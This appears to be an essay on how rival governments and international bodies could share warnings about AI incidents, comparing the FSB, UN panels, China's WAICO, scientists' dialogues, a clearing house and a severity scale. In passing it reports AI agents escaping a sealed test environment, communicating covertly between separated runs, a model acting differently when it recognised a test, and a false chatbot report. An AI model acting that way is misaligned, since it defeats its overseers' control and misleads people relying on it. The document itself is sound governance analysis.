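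National regulators collect confidential information from the banks they supervise. They bring their assessments to a committee of the Financial Stability Board, which looks for risks that no country would recognise on its own. A small secretariat in Basel drafts the reports, and the members decide by consensus what to publish and recommend. The recommendations are not binding, but members review one another's progress in carrying them out.

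The FSB has already used this method on a frontier model. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in April it was gathering members' information about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos, to share more widely among regulators and central banks. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyberattacks was the most immediate concern for the financial system, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. The members have not published what they shared, so Chinese regulators may have learned little about Mythos beyond what the press reported. But the FSB gave officials from rival states a place to discuss a particular model because they all feared the same kind of damage.

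The model may not transfer well, because a bank regulator can demand information that most governments cannot demand from AI developers. The board's purpose has also shifted. In September Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, described a body that would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Such a body would need access to American models, which Washington can cut off. By November Carney was asking for less. After meeting Xi Jinping, he said that cooperation should "at a minimum" develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons on responding to incidents (NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*).

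In its account of the meeting with Xi, Canada promised closer cooperation but named no coordinating body or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon said that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly". When asked whether the board would definitely exist, he did not answer directly and said, "We're working with our allies" (Karadeglija, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*, 2026). The FSB is an interesting model for dealing with China because China is a member, and the board will lose that feature if only allies join.

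Even a board that included China would be too slow for emergencies if it met a few times a year and decided by consensus, but it could still agree on a standard form for incident reports. The FSB published one in 2025 for cyberattacks and other operational failures at financial firms, so that a bank working in several countries would not have to describe the same incident differently to each regulator.

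### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN cannot review or veto their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). They study only non-military AI, so the false chatbot report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship would be outside their remit.

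On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. The panel traced the agents' misconduct to May and found that they had communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. Chinese and Russian officials could read these findings without anyone having to negotiate access.

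The panel also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good reason to pool reports, but the panel cannot pool what companies and governments keep to themselves, and it makes no recommendations. Its findings go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN members can discuss them. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is far too late for incident warnings, but members could use it to discuss what counts as an AI incident.

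The Security Council can meet within hours. It discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, but its meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France, which held the presidency that month, invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for rapid reporting and classification of incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could share information about threats (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

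The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted more cross-border cooperation but accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". Russia's deputy representative said that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that any dialogue should be between governments and run by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. Russia's approach would leave out the companies, which hold most of the information, and let any one government block a decision.

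Despite its objection, Washington seems willing to exchange warnings with a rival as long as the arrangement cannot become a regulator. Kratsios also said that such bodies should share good practice, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported, and two days later the White House announced its incident line with China.

If an AI agent disabled hospitals in several countries, the state where it was running could use the UN Security Council to explain publicly that nobody had ordered an attack. But the Council would be a poor place for routine reports, because its discussions are political and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution, including one about their own companies.

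### The "Call for Control"

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) two days before the Council met. They and the other first signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

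The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. The governments with the most information about frontier models had therefore made no commitments. The text is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

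The proposed institution would handle some precursor signals, because a model can cross a capability threshold before it has harmed anyone. However, governments that fear losing a lead would be slow to admit that one of their laboratories had built such a model. The signatories could begin without permission from Washington or Beijing by telling each other about incidents on their own networks, as Australia could have done after the Medicare break-in.

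### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Ten of the founders were African and 12 were Asian (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)), and the others included Russia, Brazil and Serbia. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and in August WAICO was still settling its leadership and rules (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026)). It is independent of the UN (Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026)), although the UN secretary-general attended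 the signing.

Under the agreement, the organisation should help make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its early emphasis is on development. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by Tsinghua University's CISS, highlights a stronger voice for poorer countries and 5,000 training places. The members have not announced any system for reporting incidents.

Five Eyes agencies would not give secrets to a body in Shanghai, and an American developer would have good reason not to tell it about an unrepaired flaw, given China's rule on reporting vulnerabilities. The organisation could be more useful for warnings that start in China. Many of its members are likely to use Chinese open models because they are cheap and anyone can download them. If a Chinese developer found that one of these models could easily be turned against its users, the organisation could alert dozens of governments that no G7 channel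 reaches. Kazakhstan, which helped to found the organisation and also signed the "Call for Control", could pass the warning on to the other signatories.

### Scientists' reports and meetings

Bengio chairs a regular review of research on advanced AI that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the second full edition. Its writers include researchers from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, among them the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and governments, including China's, have nominated experts to an advisory panel.

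The report gives officials in rival states the same account of the evidence. An American official who wanted to warn China that a model had recognised a test and behaved differently could cite the report instead of explaining the problem from the beginning. But the 2026 edition came out in February, months before the break-ins, and it relies on published work. Shorter updates, two of which came out in late 2025, could cover new kinds of incident sooner.

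The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and unofficial. Regular participants include Bengio and the computer scientists Stuart Russell, who is based in the United States, and Andrew Yao, who is Chinese. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists named several things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving its developers. In Venice that September, they urged governments to create an international body to connect national AI safety authorities and prepare for emergencies. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

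Scientists can discuss a failure without committing their governments to anything. They could work through an invented incident to see whether Chinese and American specialists would classify it the same way. They could also try to reproduce a fault on a public model without revealing any company's secrets. However, they may not know about the most serious incidents, and those who do usually owe their employers confidentiality. A private conversation would also be a risky way to send an urgent warning, since the recipient could not tell whether a government backed it.

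### Publication or a clearing house

Publication remains the simplest way to warn a rival. It needs no treaty or secure line, and nobody can accuse the sender of favouring China over an ally. Publishing methods or unrepaired flaws can help attackers, which is the usual objection, but a bare warning hardly does. A bigger drawback is that careful publishers leave out so much. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident reports omit sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history, which investigators may need to work out why it misbehaved.

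A clearing house would receive that material in confidence, remove details that identified the source, and send the lesson to all its members. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes names before anyone else sees the reports. The aviation regulator normally does not punish pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly. Pilots have reason to trust NASA because it has no power over their licences.

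Nuclear power offers a precedent for including rival states. After the Chernobyl accident, the companies that run the world's reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. American, Russian and Chinese operators use it to share confidential reports of faults and inspect one another's plants. Reactor operators seldom compete for the same customers, whereas AI developers compete worldwide and would gain more from a rival's secrets.

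Hiding the source is also harder when there are few developers. Suppose 12 companies could have had an incident. If the notice mentions that it happened during a hacking test, perhaps eight still fit. Adding that the model was unreleased leaves four, and the month may narrow these to one. The clearing house could refuse to issue any combination of details that fits fewer than five companies. It would then omit the month and the model's status, but could still warn that an agent had escaped from a hacking test through the software that installs programs. If even that was too revealing, it would have to wait for a second case, leaving members exposed in the meantime.

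The clearing house would need a host country that both sides trusted. Switzerland or Singapore might be acceptable, but the clearing house's staff would hold information that intelligence services wanted to steal. It could limit the damage from a theft by refusing reports of flaws that had not yet been fixed and by deleting the original reports once it had recorded their lessons.

Secret services would probably contribute little to a neutral clearing house for AI incidents, and what they did contribute might cause trouble. The United States and other countries gave the International Atomic Energy Agency intelligence on suspected nuclear weapons work in Iran, and Iran complained that it could not see some of the original documents. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. After that, rivals would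 hesitate to tell a neutral body anything. The clearing house would be safer if it took reports only from companies, safety institutes and victims. It would lose little, because governments learned about the incidents of 2026 mainly from companies.

### A common scale of severity

A scale for grading AI incidents would help all these bodies and would reveal almost nothing. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced one for nuclear events in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials consider harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside the plant, and failure of safeguards. A near miss can reach level 3 if enough safeguards failed.

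An AI scale could separate harm from failed safeguards in the same way. The Hugging Face break-in would rate low for harm but much higher for safeguards, since the agents escaped a sealed environment and OpenAI did not notice in time. Two or three levels might be enough at first, since rivals would be tempted to distort their ratings on a finer scale.

First ratings would often be wrong. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the earthquake. Governments would also be tempted to underrate their own incidents. Both the country where an agent was running and the country it entered could rate the incident, and the rules could require them to explain any difference.

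China and the United States have not signed the Paris Declaration, whose signatories have recognised the value of aligning their classifications. Both belong to the G20, and Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the group and to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A severity scale would be a modest first item for that agenda. Washington says it will not accept any international body having power over American companies, and a scale would not give one that power.
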